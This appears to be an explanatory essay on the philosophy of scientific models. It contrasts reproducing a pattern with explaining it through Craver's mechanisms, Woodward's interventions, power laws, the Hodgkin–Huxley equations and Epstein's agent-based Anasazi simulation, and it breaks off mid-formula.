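# Does a model that reproduces a pattern explain it? Possible and proven mechanisms

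## What is being claimed when a simulated rule is said to explain a pattern?

Philosophers of science distinguish a model that reproduces what a system does from a model that explains how the system does it. Carl Craver illustrates the difference in *When mechanistic models explain* with a slide rule, which has two sticks marked with numbers, each at a distance from the left-hand end proportional to its logarithm. To multiply 2 by 3, the user slides the upper stick until its 1 is above the 2 on the lower stick, finds 3 on the upper stick and reads the number below it. That number is 6, because sliding the sticks adds lengths proportional to log 2 and log 3, and log 2 + log 3 = log 6. The slide rule gives the right answers, at least to two or three figures, but it does not explain how most people multiply, because they do not do it this way.

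*Automatic activation of the shared-digit network* (Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi, 2025) reviews earlier experiments indicating that adults multiply single digits mostly by recalling the products from memory. The errors in one of those experiments fit this account. Participants answered every problem from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 aloud, and most of their wrong answers were correct for a neighbouring problem that shared a number with the one on the card. *Neighborhood consistency in mental arithmetic* gives the example 8 × 4 = 28, which is the answer to 7 × 4. Slide-rule errors are different. On a 25-centimetre scale, 28 and 32 are about a centimetre and a half apart, but a careless user misreads by perhaps a millimetre and gets 31.7 or 32.3.

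The *pattern* is the observed regularity that someone wants to explain, such as a table of correct products or the spread of city sizes across a country. A *statistic* is a number or curve that summarises one aspect of the pattern. One example is the share of answers that are right, which can be the same for a pupil and a slide rule even if they make quite different mistakes. The *generating rule* is the procedure a model runs to produce its output.

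A *mechanism*, by contrast, belongs to the system under study. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Their standard example is the signal between two nerve cells. One cell releases molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the other cell, and the voltage across that cell's membrane changes. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are the activities. They must also be organised, with the cells close together and the steps in order. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many philosophers have since dropped the word "regular" to include mechanisms that work only once.

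By this definition, the slide rule has its own mechanism, but none of its parts correspond to the parts of a person doing arithmetic.

### Three claims

Someone who says that a simulated rule explains a pattern may mean any of these:

- The rule can produce the pattern.
- The pattern favours the rule over its rivals.
- The rule did produce the pattern.

Showing that a rule *can produce* a pattern takes one successful run, or a derivation on paper, plus a statement of which features have to match and how closely. The slide rule passes this test. So does another of Craver's examples, a machine built from a children's construction set that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe. Success here yields at most a possible mechanism, and not even that if the model describes no parts or activities at all. (Craver grades models along these lines, from those that only reproduce a pattern to those that describe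 what really produces it.)

To show that a pattern *favours* one rule, a scientist has to name the rival rules and work out how probable the data would be under each. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, P(data | rule A) / P(data | rule B). If rule A is memory and rule B is the slide rule, a page of correct products gives a ratio close to 1 and favours neither, because either would yield such a page. A page with several answers like 8 × 4 = 28 gives a very large ratio, favouring memory. Even a large ratio only ranks the rules the scientist compared, so the favoured rule may still be wrong.

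The claim that the rule *did produce* the pattern needs evidence from the system itself that the parts exist, that they follow the rule, and that changing them changes the pattern. A good fit does not provide this evidence. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduce the electrical impulse of a nerve cell in great detail. They warned, as Craver emphasizes, that this success was not evidence for the mechanism they tentatively had in mind.

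The rule that produced a pattern can produce it, but the pattern may not be evidence for that rule over others that would produce the same pattern. For example, people do recall answers to multiplication problems from memory, but a page of correct answers gives no reason to think they were recalled rather than worked out on a slide rule.

### Causes and interventions

"Produce" is a causal word, and philosophers disagree about what causation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mechanisms lists four accounts. James Woodward's is probably the most helpful for judging models. On his account, one thing causes another if changing the first through an intervention would change the second. An *intervention* is a change made from outside to one part of a system, so that any further change can be attributed to that part.

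A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. Pushing the needle down by hand does not make a storm more likely. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for a value that somebody has set rather than observed. In this notation, P(storm | low reading) is higher than P(storm), but P(storm | do(low reading)) equals P(storm). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science pairs the barometer with a flagpole, whose height anyone can calculate from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, though neither explains its height.

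Not every change counts as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out the conditions that Woodward developed, partly with Christopher Hitchcock, to keep the change "surgical":

1. The intervention alone fixes the value of the part.
2. It does not reach the effect by a route that bypasses the part.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention affects the effect by such a route either.
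4. Other causes of the effect stay as they were.

A doctor who hands out a useless drug, and whose patients recover faster because they expect to, has broken condition 2.

The entry also gives a small algebraic example of why correlations cannot do the work of interventions. Let X, Y and Z be measured quantities, and let U and V stand for influences that nobody measured. Model A consists of two equations:

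Y = aX + U

Z = bX + cY + V

Substituting the equation for Y into the equation for Z gives Z = (b + ac)X + (cU + V). Model B keeps Y = aX + U and uses this new equation for Z. The two models have exactly the same solutions, so they give the same correlations among X, Y and Z. But raising Y by one unit from outside raises Z by c in model A and has no effect on Z in model B, because Y no longer appears in that equation. An experiment that changes Y will therefore distinguish the models, while more measurements of the same three quantities will not.

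Real interventions on a suspected part tend to be messier. *Dissociating Arithmetic Operations in the Parietal Cortex* reports a mental arithmetic experiment in which magnetic pulses disturbed the left angular gyrus, a brain region that many researchers connect with recalling arithmetic facts. The pulses slowed multiplication more than subtraction, which is decent evidence that the region does something in multiplication. But the slowing was smaller for products that people recalled than for products that they worked out, the opposite of what the experimenters expected, so it remains unclear what the region contributes.

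Nobody can shift a continental plate to see whether an earthquake follows. Woodward's account still covers such causes because it concerns what *would* happen under an intervention. Researchers may simulate the intervention instead, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causation points out that small-scale models and simulations can closely resemble a phenomenon and still miss its causes, because processes that the model leaves out may become important at full size.

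### Power laws

Many arguments about simulated rules concern power laws. The physicist M. E. J. Newman introduces them in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* by comparing human heights with city populations. Heights cluster around a typical value, and the tallest adult on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. The populations of American towns and cities have no typical value. In the 2000 census, New York had 8 million people and the smallest town Newman counts had 52, a ratio of at least 150,000.

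A quantity x follows a *power law* when the frequency of size x is

p(x) = C x^(−μ)

Here the exponent μ sets how fast frequency falls as size grows, and C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log p(x) = log C − μ log x

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −μ. That is why a power law looks straight on a graph whose axes are both logarithmic.

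Doubling the size changes the frequency to p(2x) = C (2x)^(−μ) = 2^(−μ) p(x). The factor 2^(−μ) does not depend on x, so doubling cuts the frequency by the same factor at any starting size. Newman gives the example of computer files with μ = 2. If 2-kilobyte files are a quarter as common as 1-kilobyte files, then 2-megabyte files are a quarter as common as 1-megabyte files. He also proves that only power laws keep their shape in this way under every change of scale, which is why physicists call them *scale-free*.

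In the *exponential distribution*, by contrast, the effect of doubling x depends on x. This distribution describes, for example, how long a radioactive atom lasts before it decays. Its formula is p(x) = (1/L) e^(−x/L), where L is the average. L acts as a typical size, because values much larger than L are very rare. Doubling x multiplies the frequency by e^(−x/L). With L = 10, this factor is about 0.37 when x doubles from 10 to 20, and about 0.007 when x doubles from 50 to 100.

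| Change in size | Frequency multiplied by, power law (μ = 2) | Frequency multiplied by, exponential (L = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 100 to 200 | 0.25 | 0.00005 |

On two logarithmic axes the exponential bends downwards, ever more steeply.

Few real distributions follow a power law over their whole range. The formula goes to infinity as size approaches zero, so the law can hold only above some minimum size, and in some data it also fails at the largest sizes.

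Newman reports the conventional view that many different mechanisms produce power laws, and that different ones apply in different cases. It is therefore risky to infer that because a power law looks the same at every scale, whatever produced it also works the same way at every scale. Researchers who make this inference treat the exponent, or the straight line, as a *scaling signature*, a statistic taken as a sign that the system behaves alike at all scales.

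### One rule for every scale, or several processes

A *uniform rule* is a single generating rule that acts the same way at every scale. Suppose, for example, that everyone with a given family name has the same chance of passing it on as anyone else, and that people occasionally adopt new names. A name with 10,000 bearers then gains new ones a thousand times as fast as a name with ten, even though the same rule applies to both. The statistician Udny Yule used a rule of this kind in 1925 to account for the number of species in a genus, and Newman considers it one of the most convincing ways to get a power law.

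A *scale-heterogeneous process* combines different processes, each with its own typical size or duration. Daily travel is probably one. People walk to the shop, drive across town to work and sometimes visit another region. *The Scales of Human Mobility* (Alessandretti, Aslak and Lehmann, 2021) analysed location data from about 700,000 people and found that their movements fell into nested areas, or "containers", with median sizes of about 3, 27, 88 and 162 kilometres. These correspond roughly to neighbourhoods, cities, urban agglomerations and regions. Yet trips pooled from all the levels look scale-free.

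Zhao, Musolesi and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the power-law distribution of human mobility through transportation modality decomposition*, had already reached a similar result when they sorted trips by mode of transport. Walking, cycling, road vehicles and trains each had their own typical trip length, and only the pooled lengths followed a power law, with a cut-off at the long end. *ScaleTraj* (2026), a paper on generating realistic journeys by computer, also treats the power law of travel as a sum of bounded distributions.

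Other researchers had attributed the same power law to a uniform rule, the *Lévy flight*, a random walk in which every step length is drawn from a single power-law distribution. Both accounts *can produce* the power law of trip lengths, so that curve alone does little to show which is correct.

Determining which model the data favour requires a wider comparison. Alessandretti and colleagues note that Lévy flights fail to reproduce some other statistics of human movement. They also tested their container model against a leading model in which people either explore new places or return to familiar ones. They fitted both models to a year of each person's movements, and the container model did significantly better on the next 50 trips. They also reject the transport account, because trips within a city, with all vehicles combined, do not follow the power law one would expect from it.

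It is harder to say whether containers actually produced the pattern. The smallest containers are smaller in more walkable areas, with a correlation of −0.96, which fits the account well but is still only a correlation. A new railway line would be closer to an intervention, provided that planners had not put it where travel was already growing. If travel has separate levels, the line should change the number and length of journeys between towns but have little effect on walks to the corner shop. A Lévy flight has one exponent for all distances, so changing it would alter both short and long trips.

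## What does Carl Craver require of a model before it counts as an explanation?

In his 2006 paper, Craver grades models on how much of a mechanism they include and, separately, on how well evidence supports the parts they include. The container model of travel falls short on both. It includes little about why people's movements fall into nested areas, and the evidence that containers produced the power law is incomplete. Craver developed his account further in his 2007 book, *Explaining the Brain*.

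Craver holds that a model explains what a system does if it correctly describes the mechanism responsible. He limits this claim to cases where a system's parts account for what the whole does, and he allows that there may be other kinds of explanation.

### Completeness and support

At the low end of the completeness scale are *phenomenal models*, which reproduce a pattern and contain nothing about what produces it. One of Craver's examples is Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen gives off:

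λ = 3645.6 × n^2 / (n^2 − 4)

Here λ is the wavelength in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) and n is a whole number above 2. Putting n = 3 gives 3645.6 × 9/5 = 6562, which is the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. Calculating the wavelengths this way requires no knowledge of electrons.

A *mechanism sketch* includes some parts and activities but has gaps. A *mechanism schema* describes a type of mechanism and deliberately omits the details that vary from case to case. A complete description would include every part, property, activity and arrangement relevant to the behaviour. Craver thinks few if any models are complete, and he does not recommend trying to make one, because nobody could keep track of so much detail or use it to predict anything.

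The support scale runs from *how-possibly* through *how-plausibly* to *how-actually* models. A how-possibly model is a guess about parts that would produce the pattern if they existed and behaved as described. Craver mentions simulations of vision written in LISP, a programming language whose basic operations take lists apart. The programmer need not believe that the brain takes lists apart. A how-plausibly model fits what scientists know about the parts, and a how-actually model describes the parts and activities that really produce the pattern.

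Povich, in *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, distinguishes the scales by how researchers move a model along each one. They make a sketch more complete by filling in what is missing, which changes the model. They turn a how-possibly model into a how-actually one by testing it, which may leave the model unchanged. A LISP program can therefore be very detailed and have no evidence to support it, whereas the physiologists of 1952 had good evidence for a sketch of the nerve impulse that was missing a large part.

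Craver and Povich define "how-actually" slightly differently. Craver requires such a model to be correct, while Povich bases the label on how much evidence supports the model. A correct guess made without evidence would qualify under Craver's wording but not under Povich's. This probably makes little difference in practice, because the only way to check whether a model is correct is to gather evidence.

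Gaps do the most harm when nobody notices them. Diagrams of mental processes often consist of boxes and arrows with labels such as "encode", "process", "inhibit" or "represent", and neuroscientists disparagingly call the people who draw them "boxologists". Craver calls these labels *filler terms* because they indicate that some activity takes place without describing it. A filler term is harmless as long as everyone treats it as a placeholder or can replace it with something they already understand, as biologists can with "coding" in DNA. But once people forget that "encode" stands for an unknown process, they have only the illusion of understanding it.

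### Why not call a phenomenal model an explanation?

Someone could accept these grades and still hold that phenomenal models explain. They could say that Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles explains the paths of the planets, and that modern astronomers use the word "explain" too strictly. Craver grants that more examples would not settle this, because they would only show how scientists use the word.

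Craver's argument is practical. Following Woodward, he holds that an explanation lets people work out what would happen if things were different, and that a deeper explanation does this for a wider range of changes. A phenomenal model summarises a regularity. A description of the mechanism also shows why the regularity holds, and therefore when it would change or break down, which gives people more control over the system.

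The difference is one of degree, as Snell's law illustrates. The law gives the angle at which light bends when it passes from water into glass, for any angle of approach, so it answers some questions about what would happen if things were different. An engineer can use it to aim a laser. But it doesn't explain why light bends at all, and Craver counts it as a phenomenal model for that question.

He finds indirect support in Daniel Povinelli's experiments with chimpanzees. The animals had learned to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick. Povinelli then gave them a tube with a trap in its floor and put the peanut to one side of the trap. Only three of seven chimpanzees learned to insert the stick at the end furthest from the peanut, which kept the peanut away from the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and could catch nothing, they kept using the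 far end. They seem to have learned a rule that worked without understanding why it worked.

The example of the chimpanzee with a stick illustrates the argument more than it supports it, because few people doubt that knowing the mechanism is useful. The dispute is over whether a model without a mechanism counts as an explanation, and the example cannot settle that.

The argument does have a consequence for how scientists should test models. Two possible mechanisms can produce the same normal behaviour and differ under unusual conditions, so Craver wants a broad description of the phenomenon before anyone tries to explain it. For a nerve impulse, that includes:

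- what sets it off
- what prevents it, such as removing the sodium from the surrounding fluid
- what alters it, such as the width of the fibre
- what happens under laboratory conditions that no animal would ever meet
- side effects that have no function

### The mapping requirement

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned the account into a test for mathematical models in neuroscience. By their test, a model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements map plausibly onto elements of the mechanism. The variables must correspond to the mechanism's components, activities, properties or organisation, and the mathematical dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among the components.

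One of the models they examine, the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model, concerns people wagging their two index fingers from side to side. The fingers can move in mirror image, both pointing inwards and then both outwards, or in parallel, both pointing left and then both right. Povich writes that when a metronome speeds people up beyond a critical rate, those who began in parallel switch to mirror image without meaning to.

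The model has a single variable, ϕ, for how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 for mirror-image movement and π for parallel movement. The equation is

dϕ/dt = −a sin ϕ − 2b sin 2ϕ

where a and b are positive numbers and b/a falls as the fingers speed up. At both ϕ = 0 and ϕ = π the right-hand side is zero, so either movement can continue if nothing disturbs it. Near ϕ = π a small disturbance grows at the rate a − 4b. This is negative while b/a is above 1/4, so the disturbance dies away. Once b/a drops below 1/4, the disturbance grows and the parallel movement collapses. Near ϕ = 0 the rate is −a − 4b, which is always negative, so mirror-image movement is stable at any speed.

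The equation reproduces both the switch and its direction, but a and b do not correspond to any particular muscle, nerve or brain region. Under the mapping requirement, the model therefore describes the fingers' movement without explaining it. Some philosophers reply that it explains the movement in another way.

A good mapping also has to cover how the parts are arranged. For example, the dense packing of sodium channels where the fibre leaves the cell body matters to the nerve impulse. A model that included all the right molecules but ignored their locations would not explain much.

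### Hodgkin and Huxley's equation

Craver's main case is Hodgkin and Huxley's (1952) model of the nerve impulse in the squid's giant nerve fibre, presented in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*. The inside of a resting nerve cell is typically 60 to 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. During an impulse, the voltage rises to about +35 millivolts and drops back within a few milliseconds. Hodgkin and Huxley had measured the underlying currents with a *voltage clamp*, which holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and records the current needed to keep it there.

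Their equation for the total current I through a patch of membrane is

I = C dV/dt + G_K n^4 (V − V_K) + G_Na m^3 h (V − V_Na) + G_L (V − V_L)

where V is the distance of the voltage from its resting value.

| Term | What it represents |
|---|---|
| C dV/dt | Current that charges the membrane, which stores charge as a capacitor does |
| G_K n^4 (V − V_K) | Current of potassium ions |
| G_Na m^3 h (V − V_Na) | Current of sodium ions |
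| G_L (V − V_L) | A small leak of other ions, mainly chloride |

Each ionic current is a conductance multiplied by a driving force, as in Ohm's law. V_K is the voltage at which there is no net flow of potassium across the membrane, so V − V_K is the driving force on potassium. G_K is the membrane's maximum potassium conductance, and n^4 is the fraction of it available at a given moment. The sodium term works the same way, with m^3 h as the fraction.

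The numbers n, m and h each lie between 0 and 1, and they are the unusual part of the model. Each follows an equation of the same form. For n it is

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where the rates α and β depend only on the voltage. If the voltage jumps to a new value and stays there, n moves exponentially towards α/(α + β), with a time constant τ = 1/(α + β).

Hodgkin and Huxley used n^4 instead of n because, in their recordings, the potassium conductance rose only after a delay when they changed the voltage, but began to fall at once when they changed it back. A fourth power reproduces this pattern. If n rises from 0 as 1 − e^(−t/τ), then n^4 has reached only 2 per cent of its final value when t = τ/2, and 56 per cent when t = 2τ. If n falls from 1 as e^(−t/τ), then n^4 falls as e^(−4t/τ) and has already lost 86 per cent of its value at t = τ/2.

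A gate with four bolts would behave in the same way. Suppose that potassium can cross at a site only when four identical particles are all in position, and that the particles move independently. If each particle has probability n of being in position, the probability that all four are is n^4. The gate is slow to open because all four particles must be in position, and quick to shut because one departure is enough. It is also very sensitive to voltage. In the fibre for which Hodgkin and Huxley tabulated values, a change of 109 millivolts raised n about threefold, from 0.315 to 0.961, and raised the potassium conductance 86-fold.

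Sodium conductance rises and then falls again even if the voltage stays at its new value, so its formula includes an additional factor, h. In m^3 h, m^3 is the probability that three activating particles are in position, and h is the probability that a separate blocking particle is out of the way. At the resting voltage and 6.3 °C, the formulas in the paper give time constants of about 0.24 milliseconds for m, 5.5 for n and 8.5 for h.

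When a stimulus makes the inside of the fibre less negative, m rises first and sodium flows in. This makes the inside even less negative, which raises m further. By the time h has fallen and n has risen, sodium has almost stopped entering and potassium is leaving, so the voltage drops back.

### What the equation got right, and what its authors concluded

Hodgkin and Huxley took their equations and constants entirely from voltage-clamp records and then calculated what a free membrane would do. They did not adjust anything afterwards to fit the impulse, which makes the agreement much more impressive than an ordinary fit. They reproduced these features fairly well:

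- the height, shape and threshold of the impulse
- the fall in the membrane's electrical resistance as it passes
- the total movements of sodium and potassium
- the refractory period, when a second stimulus has little or no effect
- the small responses to stimuli too weak to set off an impulse
- the impulse that sometimes follows when an inward current stops
- the faint oscillations after a disturbance

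They had to guess the impulse's speed, put it into the equation and integrate step by step. If the guess was wrong, V went towards plus or minus infinity, and they tried again. The speed that brought V back to rest was 18.8 metres per second, about 11 per cent below the 21.2 metres per second measured in the same fibre.

But the calculated impulse had too sharp a peak, and too much potassium was exchanged across the membrane in each impulse, a discrepancy that Hodgkin and Huxley could not satisfactorily explain.

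The result was still remarkable, but they warned readers not to treat it as evidence for their mechanism, since equations of a very different form would probably have worked just as well.

They had reason to be modest, because they had faced such choices while building the model. They could have described the sodium conductance with one variable and a more complicated equation, which would have suggested a different physical process, but two variables were simpler to apply. For potassium, they thought a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better than the fourth, but not by enough to justify the extra complication. The power corresponds to the number of particles in the physical interpretation, so that number depended partly on how much calculation they were willing to do.

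They had also seen one of their own mechanisms fail. In 1949 they had supposed that negatively charged carrier molecules moved sodium across the membrane. This gave roughly the right relation between sodium current and voltage, but it also implied that a large outward current would precede the inward one. They found no outward current that large in their later recordings.

In Craver's terms, the formulas for n, m and h are phenomenal models, and the particles are a how-possibly sketch. He quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who pointed out that lookup tables of conductances could have replaced the formulas. What physiologists already knew about ions crossing the membrane was a partial explanation, but it didn't explain how the membrane changes its permeability.

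### From gating particles to ion channels

To fill that gap, physiologists had to go beyond the electrical behaviour of whole fibres. In the decade after 1952, Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong began work from the assumptions that ions pass through water-filled pores, that the pores are proteins, that sodium and potassium have different pores, and that gates open and close them. Hodgkin and Richard Keynes had used radioactive tracers to study potassium and had come to favour the idea that its ions pass one after another through long pores.

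They called the pores "channels", which for some years was a filler term that many colleagues distrusted. In a passage Craver quotes, Hille recalls that prominent scientists at Biophysical Society meetings between 1965 and 1973 would ask anyone who used the word to declare that it had no mechanistic implications. In 1969 Kenneth Cole, the senior figure in American biophysics, wrote to Hille that he might be pushing his channel arguments too far.

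Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 paper reported that, at low conductances, a shift of only 4 millivolts multiplies the sodium conductance by e, or about 2.7. If the opening depends on a charged particle that moves across the membrane, a particle with z charges should produce this increase for every 25/z millivolts, so z must be about 6. The movement of such a particle would itself produce an electric current, called a gating current. Hodgkin and Huxley saw no sign of one and reckoned that it could hardly be more than a few per cent of the sodium current. They inferred that the gates must be sparse, with many ions passing through each.

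Later experimenters detected this small movement of charge, called the *gating charge*. On the textbook account that Craver gives, it equals the charge that moves when a positively charged coil in the sodium channel rotates as the channel opens. The gating charge apparently plays no role in the nerve's electrical activity, but Craver regards it as important evidence because two mechanisms that produce identical impulses may differ in by-products like this one.

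In the late 1970s the patch clamp, a technique for recording from a tiny area of membrane, let researchers observe one channel at a time. Levy's *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* discusses recordings from sodium channels in rat muscle cells that Sigworth and Neher published in 1980. The current through a single channel jumped between off and on at seemingly random moments. When Sigworth and Neher added several hundred of these jagged records together, they got a smooth curve like that of a whole cell.

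*Structure.* Biochemists isolated the channel proteins and worked out their sequences, and other researchers crystallised the proteins and examined them with X-rays. They found that the potassium channel has four subunits, which change shape as it opens.

| Suggestion in the 1952 paper | Later finding |
|---|---|
| Sodium and potassium may cross by separate systems | Correct: they have different channels |
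| A charged part of the membrane moves when the voltage changes | Correct: this movement is the source of the gating charge |
| Potassium crosses when four particles are in position | Partly correct: the channel has four subunits, but they twist open and do not travel across the membrane |
| A separate particle blocks the flow of sodium | Correct: experimenters can remove the blocking and leave the conductance |
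| The blocking particle responds to voltage by itself | Wrong |

The evidence on blocking came from Armstrong, Francisco Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas, who used enzymes in 1973 to eliminate inactivation selectively. In the equations, h depends on voltage and not on m, as though the blocking particle had its own voltage sensor. The experimenters concluded that the real mechanism was not entirely consistent with this. Presumably blocking follows voltage mostly because it depends on the channel opening, which responds to voltage.

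Craver attributes the matches between the equations and the channels to luck. This seems fair for the number four, since five or six might have fitted better. But it seems too harsh for the more general idea that several things have to move before potassium can cross. That idea was a sensible interpretation of the delay, and it turned out to be right.

He also uses the history to set out when scientists may treat a part as real. The part should have a stable set of properties, and independent techniques should detect it. Researchers should be able to use it to change other things, and it should exist under normal conditions and matter to the behaviour in question. Channels now meet all these conditions. The poison tetrodotoxin, for instance, blocks sodium channels and prevents the impulse. Craver admits that there is no sharp threshold, so Cole's caution in 1969 may have been reasonable.

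### Had the equations already explained the impulse?

In the sentence after their warning, Hodgkin and Huxley were much more confident. They considered it established that fairly simple changes in permeability were "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" their equations had fitted. Levy credits the philosopher Marcel Weber with bringing this sentence into the debate. Weber accepted that the formulas for n, m and h came from curve fitting, but argued that the rest of the model provides the explanation.

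Levy goes further and distinguishes a sketch, which lacks details because nobody knows them, from an *abstraction*, which lacks them because they do not matter to the question. On his reading, Hodgkin and Huxley wanted to know how molecular events add up to the behaviour of a whole fibre. For this they needed to assume only that the membrane contains many separate gates, each open or shut, and each responding to voltage independently of the others. With enough gates, the random openings average out, and the total conductance becomes a smooth function of voltage and time, regardless of whether each gate twists, slides or swings.

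Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this in 1952. They had ruled out their earlier version of the carrier mechanism. They had also found that warming the fibre makes the sodium conductance rise much faster but has little effect on its maximum, as one would expect if heat speeds up the gates without adding new ones. Levy argues that the decisive confirmation came from single-channel recordings, which did not depend on knowing the channels' structure. He also notes that physiologists have since used equations of the same form for many other nerve cells. In 1971, for example, Connor and Stevens added a second potassium current to describe nerve cells in gastropods, the group that includes snails and slugs.

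Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, defends the equations as causal and, in an important sense, explanatory. He reads the famous warning as a narrow remark that the data did not favour the chosen equations over the more complicated alternative, not as a denial that the equations have any causal meaning. He also argues from the mistake about inactivation. Experimenters could show that the equations were wrong about the blocking particle, so the equations must have implied something about how the membrane works, which a pure summary of data would not have done.

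Pence also argues that if Craver's standard required full molecular detail, nobody could meet it. He observes that physiologists still use "conformational change" for sodium channels much as Hodgkin and Huxley used "inactivation", as a label for something they do not fully understand. By that standard, nobody has explained the nerve impulse yet. He does not think Craver intends to require this much detail, since Craver allows causes at any level, including a person's social and economic status.

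Craver borrows Woodward's views on causation, which *Explanation in Neurobiology* (Woodward, 2014) applies to the difference between mechanistic and non-mechanistic explanation. The equations do rather well on the test of what would happen if things were different. A physiologist can use them to work out the effect of changing the voltage, the temperature or the concentration of sodium outside the fibre, but not to predict the effect of a mutation in the channel protein.

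Craver anticipated the general objection in 2006. He accepts that higher-level explanations exist, but says Hodgkin and Huxley were not looking for one. They wanted to find what makes the conductance change, and they knew their mathematics did not identify it. He adds that explanations without the underlying detail always let us answer fewer questions about what would happen if things were different, and he calls phenomenal models "at best shallow explanations".

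This reply works better for the conductance than for the impulse. Levy and Craver agree that the equations do not explain why the conductance changes with voltage. But given those changes in conductance, the sodium and potassium terms give a good explanation of why the voltage rises and then falls. These terms correspond to real currents that Hodgkin and Huxley had measured separately. Craver partly concedes this when he says that the equations explain a good deal once scientists add a causal interpretation. His statement that they "do not explain the action potential" therefore seems too strong.

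Leaving out the structure of the gates makes a model less complete, which may be no loss, but Levy's defence does not remove the need for evidence that the gates exist. In 1952 separate gates were a plausible idea supported by a couple of experiments. It took recordings from single channels to show that they open and close one at a time.

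## Does growing a pattern in a simulation explain it?

Social scientists can rarely observe the people they study as closely as physiologists observed single ion channels, and some rely much more on simulation. They use *agent-based models*, in which a programmer gives each simulated person, household or firm its own attributes and rules, lets them interact, and sees what pattern emerges in the population.

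Joshua Epstein, who helped to popularise these models, has a motto for them: "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it." To grow a pattern is to run an agent-based model that produces it. Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, writes the motto in logical notation:

∀x (¬Gx ⊃ ¬Ex)

Here Gx means that someone has grown x, and Ex means that someone has explained x. The formula means that, for any x, if nobody has grown x, then nobody has explained it. This is equivalent to Ex ⊃ Gx, or "if someone has explained x, someone has grown it". The converse, Gx ⊃ Ex, does not follow, just as "all squares are rectangles" does not imply that all rectangles are squares.

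Epstein argues that a model must be able to generate a pattern to explain it, but that generating the pattern is not enough. He imagines a simulation in which villagers arrive at exactly the right settlements by stumbling around backward and blindfolded. This rule for moving would have *generative sufficiency*, because running it is enough to produce the pattern, but nobody would accept it as an account of how the real villagers behaved.

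### Is growing a pattern even necessary?

Taken literally, Epstein's formula covers every x, which is too broad. In the same paper, he explains why heavy and light objects fall at the same rate by deducing it from Newton's laws, without any agents. He presumably means the formula to cover only large-scale social patterns.

Theorists in economics and game theory often explain a pattern by showing that it is a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which nobody would gain by changing only their own behaviour. Epstein objects that this shows why people would stay in the pattern once they reached it, but not how they could reach it or how long that would take. Some proofs do not identify the equilibrium at all. For example, one theorem shows that the number of equilibria in a certain class of economies is always odd, but gives no method for finding any of them.

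This complaint is reasonable, and a simulation answers it by giving at least one route to the pattern, though it doesn't establish that real people took that route. The motto is also partly a decision about how to use the word "explain", and an economist could reject that usage.

How much of a pattern a modeller has to grow depends on how the pattern is described. Epstein gives the example of three people who share six units of wealth in the ratio 3:2:1. The shares can be assigned in six ways, and he counts a model as successful if it produces any of them. This standard makes sense if the question is why wealth is unequal, but a model could meet it even if it made the wrong person rich every time.

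### Candidate or explanation?

In *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies* (2009), Till Grüne-Yanoff quotes a 1999 article in which Epstein called a rule that generates a pattern a "candidate explanation". Epstein held the same view in 2005, when he wrote that if several rules generate the pattern, researchers need further evidence to choose among them, perhaps from psychology experiments.

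Epstein and his co-authors claimed more for their best-known model. In *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi*, Axtell, Epstein and colleagues (2002) wrote that to explain a history is to specify agents that generate it, and that by this criterion their account "goes a long way toward explaining this history". But the criterion includes the converse that Epstein rejected three years later, that generating a pattern is enough to explain it. It would also count the blindfolded villagers as an explanation.

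### The Artificial Anasazi

Long House Valley covers 96 square kilometres of north-eastern Arizona. The Kayenta Anasazi, ancestors of the modern Pueblo peoples, lived there from about 1800 BC until they abandoned it in about AD 1300. The pattern to be explained is how many households lived in the valley from AD 800 onwards, and where they lived. Archaeologists estimated the number of households from the remains of houses.

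Axtell and colleagues began with the climate. Tree rings gave them a drought index for each year, and pollen and sediments gave them slower changes in groundwater and in the flood plain. They converted these into the amount of maize that each hectare could have produced each year, using a statistical relationship between drought and crop yields in south-western Colorado. They then added households, which followed these rules:

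1. A household has five members and needs 800 kilograms of maize a year, or 160 per person. It can store two years' supply.
2. Each April it adds its stores to the harvest it expects, judging by last year's. If the total will not last the year, it moves.
3. It takes the nearest plot that nobody farms or lives on and that should yield enough food. If there is none, it leaves the valley.
4. It builds its home near the plot, on less productive land and as close to water as possible.
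5. During its fertile years it may split, and the new household takes a share of its grain. By default the chance is 12.5 per cent a year.
6. It dies out at a set age, by default 30.

The rules contain no trade, warfare, religion or political authority.

An earlier version of the model had reproduced the general course of the population but with far too many people. Whenever the modellers changed the household parameters to reduce the population, it collapsed too early. For the 2002 version, they let households differ in the age at which they died out, the age at which they stopped splitting, and their yearly chance of splitting. The model drew each household's values at random from three ranges, and the ends of those ranges gave six adjustable numbers. The average harvest and its variance brought the total to eight.

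They searched for the values that brought the simulated population closest to the archaeologists' estimate. If S(t) is the simulated number of households in year t and H(t) is the estimated number, the error is

(Σ |S(t) − H(t)|^p)^(1/p)

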